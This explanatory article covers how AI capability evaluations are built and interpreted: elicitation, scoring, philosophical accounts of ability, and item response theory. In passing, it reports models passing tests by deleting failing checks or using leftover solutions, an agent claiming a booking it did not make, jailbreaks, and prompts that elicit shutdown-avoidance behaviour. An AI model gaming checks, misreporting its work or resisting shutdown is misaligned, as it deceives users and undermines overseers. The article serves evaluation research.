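# What Capability Evaluation Results Show About What an AI Model Can Do

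## What does an evaluation record, and what is inferred from it?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as chemistry questions to answer, faulty computer programs to fix or documents to summarise, and scores what it produces. Most of these models are large language models, which read and write text and, when other software connects them to tools, can also run code, search files or browse the web. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with its own scoring method, so that different people can give many models the same test. Evaluators usually report one number, the share of tasks on which the model succeeded.

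Developers use such numbers to compare a new model with older ones, companies use them to choose a product, and governments use them to judge risk. But in January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for evaluating AI were only beginning to emerge. Later that year the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued its own guide, *Best Practice*. It covers how to choose, run and debug an automated test, but not how to interpret the results.

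Readers usually draw conclusions that go beyond what happened in the test. For example, a newspaper reports that a model can program, or a safety team reports that it cannot break into a well-defended network. These are capability claims, statements that a model has or lacks some ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object that people present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of capability.

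*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) names the parts of an evaluation, based on the designs of many existing tests, and these names help show where inferences enter. The target is the ability being tested and the purpose of testing it. The task specifies a problem. The evaluated subject is the model, identified by name and version, and the conditions under which it runs. Inputs are the test items and the prompts that contain them. The evaluation instance is the criteria for a good answer and whoever applies them. Measurement turns those judgements into numbers, and result analysis examines the numbers for patterns and the effects of chance. The framework prescribes no order, but in an actual test each part feeds the next.

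### From a task to a claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model repairs software, so she collects 100 short programs, each with one fault. In one, a function that reads dates crashes on 29 February. Real benchmarks take a similar form. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, SWE-bench Verified uses problems that users reported in popular Python projects, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others.

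The evaluator decides which faults to include in the tasks and how to describe them. If she does not say where to save the corrected file, and the scoring program looks in only one folder, the model may fail even though its repair is correct. Anthropic reports that an audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found this kind of mismatch between task description and scoring.

The description then goes into a prompt, the exact text that the model receives. The evaluator chooses the prompt's wording and layout, and whether to add worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Language models are sensitive to these details, including ones that would hardly affect a human reader. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark typically presents each question in a single hand-written phrasing, so the score reflects both the model's grasp of the problem and its response to that phrasing.

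Most evaluators try several prompts before settling on one. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. With too little elicitation, the results understate what the model can do. But if an evaluator adjusts the prompt until the model does well on 100 tasks, then reports results on those same tasks, she has fitted the prompt to the test. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen for the final result. At that ratio, an evaluator who wants to report on 100 tasks needs about 330 to 500 in all.

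The model also works through a harness, the software that passes it the prompt, lets it open files and run commands, stores earlier steps, allows or forbids retries, and stops it at some limit. One such limit is the token budget, which caps how much text the model may generate on a task. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The news site The Decoder reports that, in work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), success on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. If an evaluator stops at one million tokens to save money, the result partly reflects that limit. The model's name may not fully identify what was tested either, because companies that serve the same model can differ in how much text they let it take in at once or how coarsely they store its internal numbers. The International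 Network warns that the model's capabilities may differ materially as a result.

Each attempt produces a raw output, which in this example is an altered program file and a log of every command the model ran and every message it wrote. The evaluator has to decide which of these to score, because a model may say it fixed the fault when the file is unchanged. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps) that tells a customer her flight is booked, even though the airline's database may not contain a reservation.

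The scorer, which may be a program, a written rule, a person or another model, turns the raw output into a mark. For code, evaluators usually run the result and use small test programs to check whether the date function now returns the right answer. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) classes this method as objective for well-defined tasks, though it works only where there is something to execute. The mark can still be wrong in either direction. A model can pass by removing the check that fails or by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Conversely, on a benchmark task about booking a flight, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but it failed the task as written.

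In the invented test, an attempt gets a mark of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so a repair that misses one rare case gets the same mark as an empty file. The evaluator runs every task three times because the same model can produce different output each time. The three attempts at the date function get 1, 0 and 1. The model succeeds in all three attempts on 40 tasks, in two on 20, in one on 20, and in none on the remaining 20.

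Now she needs an overall score. Averaging over the 300 attempts gives 180 successes, or 60%. If she counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeded, the score is 80%; if she requires all three to succeed, it is 40%. All three scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the others. The plain average also gives easy and hard tasks the same weight. Jo and Wilson connect this practice with classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model of human testing in which a score is a true score plus random error. The average is also subject to chance. Its standard error is about 4 percentage points, so another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have produced 56% or 64%.

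Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of repairing short programs that each contain one fault. That result fits the description "repairs single faults in short programs", but it also fits "understands code" and "recognises faults that resemble well-known ones". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on Nelson Goodman's point that such descriptions can agree on every case observed so far and differ on the next one. More tasks of the same narrow kind may not decide between them. A shared label is little help either, because two benchmarks that claim to measure "reasoning capability" may, as Bordes and colleagues observe, implement that idea in incompatible ways. Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures the ability that people say it measures.

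The evaluator finally writes the capability claim, which is the sentence other people will repeat. She could write that a named version of the model, in a particular harness and with a budget of one million tokens, can repair single faults in short programs about 60% of the time. She could also write just that the model can repair software, which leaves out the version, the harness, the budget and the size of the programs. Reynolds describes how easily the word "model" hides these omissions. A developer tests "the model", a customer uses "the model", and people take the shared word to show that what was deployed is continuous with what was tested.

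### Five statements from one score

People might cite the same 60% score as evidence for at least five claims: that the model did the task, that it can do the task under the test conditions, that it can do it reliably, that it cannot do it, and that people can do it with the model's help. Each claim goes beyond the score in a different way.

A 1 in the results means that the checks passed. That the model repaired the date function is an inference from that score, and it is false if the model rewrote the check instead. Somebody has to look at the log to find out which happened, and how much a later reader can verify depends on what the evaluator kept. The data format in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) requires the name of the evaluation, the source of its tasks and an array of results, but makes the time of the run and the name of the software that ran the model optional. The International Network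 wants evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, because without these details the logs may be impossible to interpret later.

The claim *it can do this under these conditions* extends beyond the evaluator's 300 attempts to attempts that nobody has made. These include the same tasks next week and presumably other faults from the same task family, which is the whole set of tasks that the claim is about. The word "can" also turns a count of past events into a claim about a standing property of the model, and there are competing accounts of what that property is. Somebody also has to list the conditions. Carro and colleagues would include how the evaluator gained access to the model, the model's settings and tools, the limits on tokens or queries and, where applicable, the hardware.

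The claim *it can do this reliably* is about repeated attempts at the same task, which an average over many tasks doesn't measure. A model can score 60% by always solving 60 of the 100 tasks and never the other 40, or by solving each task in three attempts out of five. The difference matters to anyone about to hand over the date function. Running each task three times helps only a little. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will pass three in a row about 42% of the time, so the model may fail fairly often on some of the 40 tasks it passed all three times in the invented test.

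The claim *It cannot do this* would presumably rest on the 20 tasks that the model never solved. But it also covers set-ups that the evaluator did not try, such as other prompts, better tools, further training or a longer run. Sometimes the budget alone determines whether a model succeeds. AISI tests models on a simulated computer network, The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A faulty test can also produce a score of zero. Anthropic says that when the strongest models have a 0% success rate over many attempts, it is most often a sign of a broken task.

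A model may also refuse to work on one of the 20 programs, such as a tool for guessing passwords, and the scorer will mark the refusal 0 like any other failure. Such a refusal is evidence about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Someone who reads all 20 zeros as inability confuses the two. Carro and colleagues draw a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. They note that a failure of performance does not necessarily imply a lack of competence.

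The claim *people can do this with its help* is about people as well as the model, but in the invented test nobody read the repairs, corrected them or asked a second question. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, and studying it requires a comparison, for instance with people who have only an internet search. Carro and colleagues exclude studies of real-world impact from their account of capability evaluations, since these typically involve human subjects and treat the system's assistance as an intervention whose effect researchers must measure. The 60% result doesn't show whether the model would help or hinder people, or by how much. A programmer who cannot tell good repairs from bad ones may lose more time on the failures than she saves on the successes. A model that seldom completes a repair might still help her by pointing to the right line.

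Reynolds distinguishes four things that arguments from a benchmark to a product typically conflate: the responses on the benchmark, the output of an application that uses the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of relying on it. The score measures the responses. A firm that wants to know how the model affects its own staff's work could have them repair its own programs, some with the model and some without, and would not need the benchmark score to draw a conclusion.

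## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Two evaluators can agree on every score in a test and still disagree about whether the model can repair software, because they mean different things by "can". Researchers use the word in at least four ways. On the protocol view, a model can do a task if it does the task under a stated test procedure. On the best-conditions view, it can do a task if it reliably does so under some conditions, even if nobody normally runs it that way. On the conditional view, it can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it tries. On the internal-competence view, an ability is a mechanism inside the model that produces its successes, and the evidence for it comes partly from examining the model's internals.

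### Performance under a stated protocol

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) defines capability as what an AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He limits his claims to the protocol because several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings may fit the same outputs. His experiment shows how much results can depend on the protocol. He gave Qwen3-30B Instruct 76 scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, and had another model label the responses. When he added a short instruction to put finishing its objective first, 81.69% of the responses showed such behaviour. When he instead added an instruction to be open and comply with human overrides, 2.82% did. These figures measure what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, but wording also affects scores on ability tests.

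*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) includes the test conditions in its definition of capability. The paper studies multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, on tasks that depend on earlier steps. For example, a model may have to read two values off a chart before it can subtract one from the other. The paper defines capability on a task X as P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability of success when the experimenter puts the earlier steps into state a. "Natural capability" is the success rate when the experimenter supplies nothing, "intrinsic capability" is the rate when the experimenter supplies correct results for the earlier steps, and "resilience capability" is the rate when the supplied results are false. Suppose a model subtracts correctly on 50% of charts unaided and on 95% when it receives the two values. A firm that wants its charts processed needs the 50% figure, while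 an engineer checking whether subtraction is the weak point needs the 95% figure.

Some versions of the protocol view depend less on a single test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure may result from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a misread answer, so the paper combines results from many similar items before drawing any conclusion about ability.

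The protocol view makes claims easy to check, but it can't express some things that evaluators want to say. If a new prompt raises a score from 20% to 85%, most evaluators would say that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had. On the protocol view, two protocols gave two results. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that people ascribe many abilities for which no benchmark exists, such as organising one particular user's calendar. Researchers may never agree on a benchmark for other abilities, such as writing beautiful poetry. Harding and Sharadin conclude that benchmarks can supply evidence of an ability but can't be part of its definition.

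### Success under some conditions

On the best-conditions view, a model can do a task if and only if it reliably does the task across the relevant queries under some set of background conditions. A query is a problem to solve, such as a pair of numbers to add. The background conditions include the prompt that carries the query, the way software splits text into tokens, and the method of choosing an output from the probabilities the model computes. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as the model's surroundings rather than as part of the model, but they admit that this division is largely a convention.

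They call this the orthodox analysis and suggest that most people in machine learning work with it. They offer no survey, but common practice fits their claim. Evaluators add worked examples to a prompt, or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and treat the better score as closer to what the model can do. People make the same assumption when they find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and conclude that the model could answer them all along.

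Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. They computed the difference in internal activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text, between a variant of a model that showed step-by-step reasoning and one that did not. They then used a linear transformation to adapt that difference to another model, and added it at every layer as that model ran. This raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B on a mathematics benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%, without further training or any instruction to reason in steps. The version of Qwen1.5-7B that its developer had trained to follow instructions reached 18.2% with such an instruction.

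Their formal definition of a capability, however, is stricter than the best-conditions view. It requires the model's average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, to stay significantly above a baseline and to hold up when the wording changes slightly. One excellent prompt among a hundred ordinary ones would hardly change that average, though it would be enough on the best-conditions view.

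The phrase "some conditions" excludes too little. An evaluator could write a prompt template that inserts the correct sum after every addition problem and tells the model to repeat it. The model would be right nearly every time, and on the best-conditions view it would count as able to add. It is also very hard to show that a model can't do something, since nobody can try every prompt.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

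Harding and Sharadin begin with three requirements for any account of ability. They illustrate these requirements with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

One requirement is reliability. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may have guessed, so an examiner should show him many. A hypothetical model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. By luck it could produce any text a real language model could write, yet hardly anyone would say that it can write essays or prove theorems. The more reliably a model does a task, the stronger the evidence that it can do it.

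An account must also distinguish competence from performance, as cognitive scientists do, following Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. Kevin does not lose his ability to spot forgeries when the light is poor. Similarly, changing the prompt may change a model's score without changing its ability, and an account should explain how that is possible.

The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, is that accidental success should not count as evidence. Kevin might have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the user asks, then asks for 23 + 34. In another version, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, then asks the same question. The model answers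 57 both times, which is correct but is not evidence that it can add.

The conditional analysis adds a condition to the orthodox analysis to meet all three requirements. On this analysis, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. In terms of probability, the best-conditions view requires some conditions B for which P(success | B) is high, whereas the conditional analysis requires some B for which P(success | attempt, B) is high.

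Harding and Sharadin call an output of this kind a case of the model "trying", but they make no claim about whether the model has a will or intentions. They judge an explanation by what it predicts about other inputs. They therefore count an output as an attempt at a task if it changes when the input is changed in a way that is relevant to the task, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant.

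Suppose a model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change for addition, so the answer should change. Rewording the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant change, so the answer should remain 57. If the model responds to both changes this way, its original answer counts as an attempt to add, and the attempt succeeded because 57 is the correct sum.

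If the evaluator puts an instruction to output 57 before the question and the model still answers 57 when 24 replaces 23, the output does not count as an attempt to add. A better explanation is that the model repeats the number in the instruction. The evaluator can check this by changing 57 to 61 in the instruction, which should change the answer to 61, and by replacing "output" with "say", which should not change the answer.

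The instruction to output a random number shows why the test needs both halves. If a model follows that instruction, its answer will probably change when 24 replaces 23, as it would if the model were adding. But its answer will probably also change when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the model chose evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it would give 57 again only about one time in eleven. The instruction therefore fails the second half of the test.

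A model can pass the test even if its answers are wrong. If it answers 56 to both wordings of 23 + 34, and 57 to 24 + 34, it counts as trying to add and failing. It can also pass while using the wrong method, if the evaluator picks her changes badly. For example, a model that adds the tens and the units separately and never carries answers 57 to 23 + 34 and 58 to 24 + 34, however she words the question. Its answers differ from those of addition only when a sum requires carrying, such as 27 + 34, where it answers 51 instead of 61. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evaluator must find inputs for which the rival explanations predict different answers, so she has to think of those explanations first.

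They turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing the task and as succeeding at it, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every query into an input, run the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
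5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tried. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

Separating attempts from successes helps explain what different techniques do to a model. On this account, worked examples in a prompt help mainly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to prevent outputs such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes models attempt harmful tasks less often but usually leaves the ability in place, since a jailbreak or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

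The account also affects how evaluators should compare models. The same prompt may hamper some models more than others, so giving it to every model can be unfair. The authors would instead look for the conditions that suit each model best, and would exclude prompts that give the answer away by using their test for whether a model is trying. Carro and colleagues cite this definition of capability in their evaluation framework.

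### The older debate about "can" and "if"

Philosophers were using "if" to explain "can" long before language models existed. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the idea to David Hume and then to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. Moore meant this only for the sense of "can" that matters to free will. Later philosophers wanted to cover every ability, and "choose" caused problems because people do some things without choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something they are able to do but fail. J. L. Austin discussed many such counterexamples, to "choose" and to other verbs. By the 1960s, defenders of the analysis had largely settled on "try".

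Models fail at things they can do as often as people do, because a model's output usually varies from one run to the next. Harding and Sharadin's account allows for such failures, since its conditional has to hold only reliably, not every time.

Austin also distinguished three uses of "can", which ascribe an ability, an opportunity, or both. In one of Kittle's examples, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Ben can swim, but he can't save the child. Philosophers often call this the difference between generic and specific ability. For example, Jian may be able to hit a home run in general but not off the next pitch.

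Harding and Sharadin define generic ability, but they apply the distinction between generic and specific ability to models in use. Suppose a content filter blocks every harmful answer before a user sees it. The model keeps its generic ability to produce such answers but lacks the specific ability to deliver them in that product. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of problems may lack the generic ability to solve problems of that kind, yet have the specific ability in a setting where no unfamiliar problem comes up. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, draw a similar distinction for risk management. They count an AI system's capabilities and propensities as intrinsic, and its permissions and affordances (the resources and opportunities around it) as extrinsic. People can restrict these extrinsic factors without first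 establishing what the system is able to do.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. In his example, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but his aversion makes him unable to try. The conditional is therefore true even though Larry can't take a red sweet. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection.

Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so well that no prompt could ever get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, although it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply that this conditional may have no definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin. They can also borrow an amendment that Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed for human agents in 2017, under which an agent can do something only if some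 action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces an output that counts as the action.

Kittle rejects the amendment for human beings. Mandelkern and his co-authors count an action as practically available if the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it. But Larry might not know about his phobia, so he could decide in favour of taking a red sweet and still be unable to try. More fundamentally, Kittle argues that the analysis is circular. Philosophers who rely on "try" usually hold that trying to do something is simply acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Asking whether Larry can try therefore repeats the original question. An extra condition would have to answer that question to stop Larry from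 being a counterexample, but the "if" would then be unnecessary.

Larry's hidden phobia is not a direct problem for Harding and Sharadin, because they measure availability as a probability, which doesn't involve reasonable decisions. The charge of circularity applies only partly. Their basic definition is not circular, because they define an attempt by how outputs respond to changed inputs, without using the word "can". Under the amendment, though, whether the model can make the attempt depends on a probability, and somebody has to decide how low is too low. That probability also depends on the prompt, so the verdict again depends on how widely the evaluator has searched.

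Two of Kittle's other objections are less serious for Harding and Sharadin's account. He argues that ability can't always be judged against normal conditions, since Mary may be able to memorise a pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Harding and Sharadin require only some set of conditions, which may differ between models. Kittle also observes that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to do anything, so an analysis based on trying can't cover every use of "can". Harding and Sharadin claim to cover only machine learning models. A critic might still ask why a model should have to try if an asteroid doesn't. Presumably it's because an asteroid's mass explains the destruction, whereas a model's correct answer may have nothing to do with the problem it was set.

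### Discarded outputs and the limits of behaviour

The protocol's most unusual feature is that it excludes outputs that fail the test for trying. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which ten pass the test and nine of those are correct. Its success rate is 90% among attempts, although only nine of the 100 outputs are successful attempts. Anyone relying on the model would want to know the second figure. Harding and Sharadin reply that the evidence is weaker when the model tries on fewer queries, and that evaluators should be wary when it tries on only a narrow range of them. They add that when people care about what a model will do, it makes sense to report how often it tries.

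That rate is a propensity rather than an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that more of a capability always improves performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model that attempts every request may be as undesirable as one that attempts very few.

The behavioural test can also overstate a model's ability. If a model is unreliable at arithmetic, its answer to 23 + 34 may change with the wording of the question. Under the test, those outputs don't count as attempts, so the failures are left out of the calculation, even though we would naturally say that the model tries and often fails. Fixing the test in advance, as the protocol requires, stops an evaluator from discarding failures she dislikes, but a badly designed test can still exclude too many.

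Evaluators also cannot always apply the test. In translation, almost any change to the text may be relevant, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. It is also hard to know how much an evaluator must reword a question before it no longer resembles memorised material. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge both problems. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, such as understanding language and merely being sensitive to which words occur together. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same outputs. It proposes to demonstrate this by building systems that lack the relevant cognitive processes but match the outputs or benchmark scores of systems to which people attribute cognition.

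Harding and Sharadin reply that the behavioural test is only one way to apply their definition. The definition concerns the best explanation of the output, and an evaluator may have to look inside the model and alter its internal representations to find it. They set no figure for "reliably", and the threshold depends on the ability. For something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

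### Competence inside the model

On the internal-competence view, examining a model's internal workings is central to judging what it can do. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Test theorists also speak of a hidden ability, but they estimate it as a quantity from right and wrong answers, without examining how the model computes those answers.

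*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of competence that ordinary scoring would miss. A false-belief test checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model with no training in following instructions may fail because it can't answer in the required format, but it may still assign a higher probability to the correct continuation of the story than to the incorrect one. Those probabilities show more than the written answer does, though they don't show how the model arrived at them.

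Interventions on internal activations come closer to showing how a model solves a problem. Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret their results as support for the hypothesis that capabilities correspond to directions in a model's internal space, which researchers can isolate and transfer to another model. The rise from 8.0% to 20.1% indicates that something already in the second model responded to the added direction. But the model still failed on about four problems in five, and the researchers use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably. They found a direction that makes successful reasoning more likely, but they did not explain the rules by which the model solves a problem.

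It is also unclear which internal rules count as competence. BERT, an older language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly because it tended to accept a conclusion if all its words appeared in the premise. That shortcut would lead it to infer "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". If BERT has internal states that track shared words, those states explain many of its correct answers. They might amount to a limited competence at inference or only to a competence at spotting shared words. *Representation in large language models* draws a comparison with a person who finds her way by a rule about right turns and would get lost if a road were blocked or she were in another city. The problem with such a rule is that it fails when conditions change, and an evaluator discovers that by watching behaviour. Harding and Sharadin are more permissive.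 If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, they would say that he can detect forgeries.

Others doubt that the distinction between competence and performance fits language models. People find sentences with nested clauses, such as "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", harder with each extra level, and linguists usually blame limited working memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current language models handle such sentences. That may be right, but the argument does not extend easily to other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets raise success on software tasks, which suggests that limits on resources can hide what a model is able to do.

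The kind of competence at issue also matters. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* is about competence in the human or biological sense, which is more than most evaluators need to establish. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against reading human traits into a model's output too readily, but also against dismissing an ability because the model exercises it in an unfamiliar way. There is also a practical obstacle, because an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies cannot alter its activations.

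### One result on four views

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 arithmetic word problems, with random sampling switched off so that the same input gives the same answer. The model solves 20 with a plain prompt and 85 after she spends weeks improving the prompt. She then keeps the improved prompt but rewords every problem without changing the numbers or the correct answer, and the model solves 30.

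On the protocol view, her three results don't contradict each other. The model solves 20%, 85% or 30% of the problems, depending on the prompt and the wording, and she should report each figure with its conditions. The view doesn't single out any of these figures as the model's real ability.

On the best-conditions view, the 85% matters most, and if that rate is reliable enough, the model can solve these problems. Whether it can solve arithmetic word problems in general depends on which queries she includes. If she counts both wordings equally, its success rate with the improved prompt falls to 57.5%, and she would have to keep looking for a prompt that works on both.

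On the conditional view, rewording is an irrelevant change, so it should not have altered the answers. At least 55 correct answers did change, and she must discard them as non-attempts. Suppose the 30 problems solved after rewording were all among the original 85, their answers change when she alters the numbers, as they should, and five of the 15 wrong answers pass the same tests. She then has 35 attempts and 30 successes, or about 86%. Taken literally, the protocol may allow her to conclude that the model can do the task, even though she has discarded 65 of its 100 answers. If the remaining 35 problems all involve small numbers, the evidence supports only a claim about small numbers.

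On the internal-competence view, none of the three scores is enough to establish whether the model has the capability. The score might have dropped from 85% to 30% because the model relied on familiar phrasing, or because the new wording made the problems harder to read even though the model still had a sound method of calculation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation allows for the model having it. To choose between the explanations, the evaluator could look for internal states that represent the quantities in a problem, alter one, and see whether the answer changes by the right amount.

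## How can the same answers yield different estimates of ability?

Some evaluators set aside the argument over "can", treat ability as a quantity, and estimate it from right and wrong answers. They need a rule to do this, and two reasonable rules may give different estimates for the same model. Most of these rules come from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing. Jo and Wilson call them theories of capability because each specifies what ability is and how it leads to right and wrong answers.

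### What an average assumes

The most common rule is to average the marks, and its basis is classical test theory:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true score, so strong test-takers are no luckier than weak ones. If a pupil could sit many equivalent versions of an exam, her average score would approach θ. For an AI model, θ is the average chance of success on the kind of question in the benchmark.

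An evaluator who averages a model's results on 100 faulty programs treats every program as equally informative about ability. That may suit a firm that expects to meet the same mix of faults. It suits someone who wants to know how good the model is at programming less well, because strong and weak models may differ sharply on some programs and hardly at all on others.

Averages also mislead when models have answered different questions. A model that took only the easy half of a test may outscore a better one that took only the hard half. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found, using only simulated data, that averaging can fail badly when many results are missing and the questions also vary in difficulty.

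### Ability as a position on a scale

Item response theory takes its name from "item", the testers' word for a single question. In this theory θ is a position on a scale rather than a success rate. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on θ and on two properties of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around that point. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 answers it correctly 88% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 does so 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of high ability when the discrimination is 2 than when it is 0.5.

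Suppose the evaluator gives models A and B the same four faulty programs, all of difficulty 0. Two have a discrimination of 2 and the other two have 0.5. Model A repairs only the pair with discrimination 2, and model B repairs only the pair with discrimination 0.5, so both score 50%.

To estimate a model's ability, she looks for the θ that makes its actual answers most probable. With this formula, it is the θ that satisfies the equation

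sum of a over the correct answers = sum of a × P(correct) over all the questions

For model A, the left side is 2 + 2 = 4. At θ = 0.86, the formula gives an 85% chance of success on each program of discrimination 2 and 61% on each of the others, so the right side is 4 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.61, or about 4. For model B, the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the solution is θ = −0.86. On a fifth program of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, she would expect A to succeed about 70% of the time and B about 30%. Four answers are very little evidence, so each estimate has a large standard error, about 0.9. If the same pattern continued over 400 programs, the estimates would stay the same and the standard errors would shrink.

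Now suppose all four programs have a discrimination of 1. The left side is 2 for both models, so both get θ = 0. Whenever the discriminations are equal, the left side depends only on how many answers are correct, so models with equal accuracy on the same questions get equal ability estimates.

This is true even if the questions differ in difficulty, which surprises many people. A model that solves two hard questions and fails two easy ones gets the same estimate as a model that does the reverse, because in this formula the first model's unexpected failures cancel out its unexpected successes. Difficulty does affect the comparison when models are given different questions, because the right side of the equation then differs between them.

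Adaptive tests use this. After each answer, a program updates the estimate of θ and picks the question that should be most informative, usually one with high discrimination that the model has a roughly even chance of getting right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. They also found that three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the variation between models. Refusal strictness is a propensity rather than an ability. The same mathematics can estimate either, so researchers have to decide which one they have measured.

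Because the difficulties and discriminations aren't known in advance, Jo and Wilson estimate them together with the abilities, using the answers of all the models, and set the average ability to zero. An ability of 0.86 is therefore relative to the other models in the sample. The method also requires each model's result on each question, not just its overall percentage. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish those results so that other researchers can check whether individual questions work as intended, and whether a benchmark partly measures something irrelevant, such as how the answers are formatted.

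Model B's low estimate is also open to challenge. Its two successes get little weight because, among the other models, success on those programs is only weakly related to success on the rest. The descriptions of those programs may be unclear, in which case the low weight is fair. But the programs may instead require a separate skill that B has and A lacks, which a single number can't represent.

### Skills, slips and guesses

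Skill-mastery models, which psychometricians call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the single number with a list of skills that the test-taker has or has not mastered. Somebody must first write down which skills each question requires. In Jo and Wilson's example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The chance of a correct answer is then:

P(correct) = 1 − s, if the test-taker has the required skills

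P(correct) = g, if not

The slip probability, s, allows for mistakes by a test-taker who has the skills, and the guess probability, g, allows for correct answers by luck or by a shortcut. A test-taker needs every listed skill under the strict version of the rule but only one under the lenient version, which makes sense if there are several ways to solve the problem.

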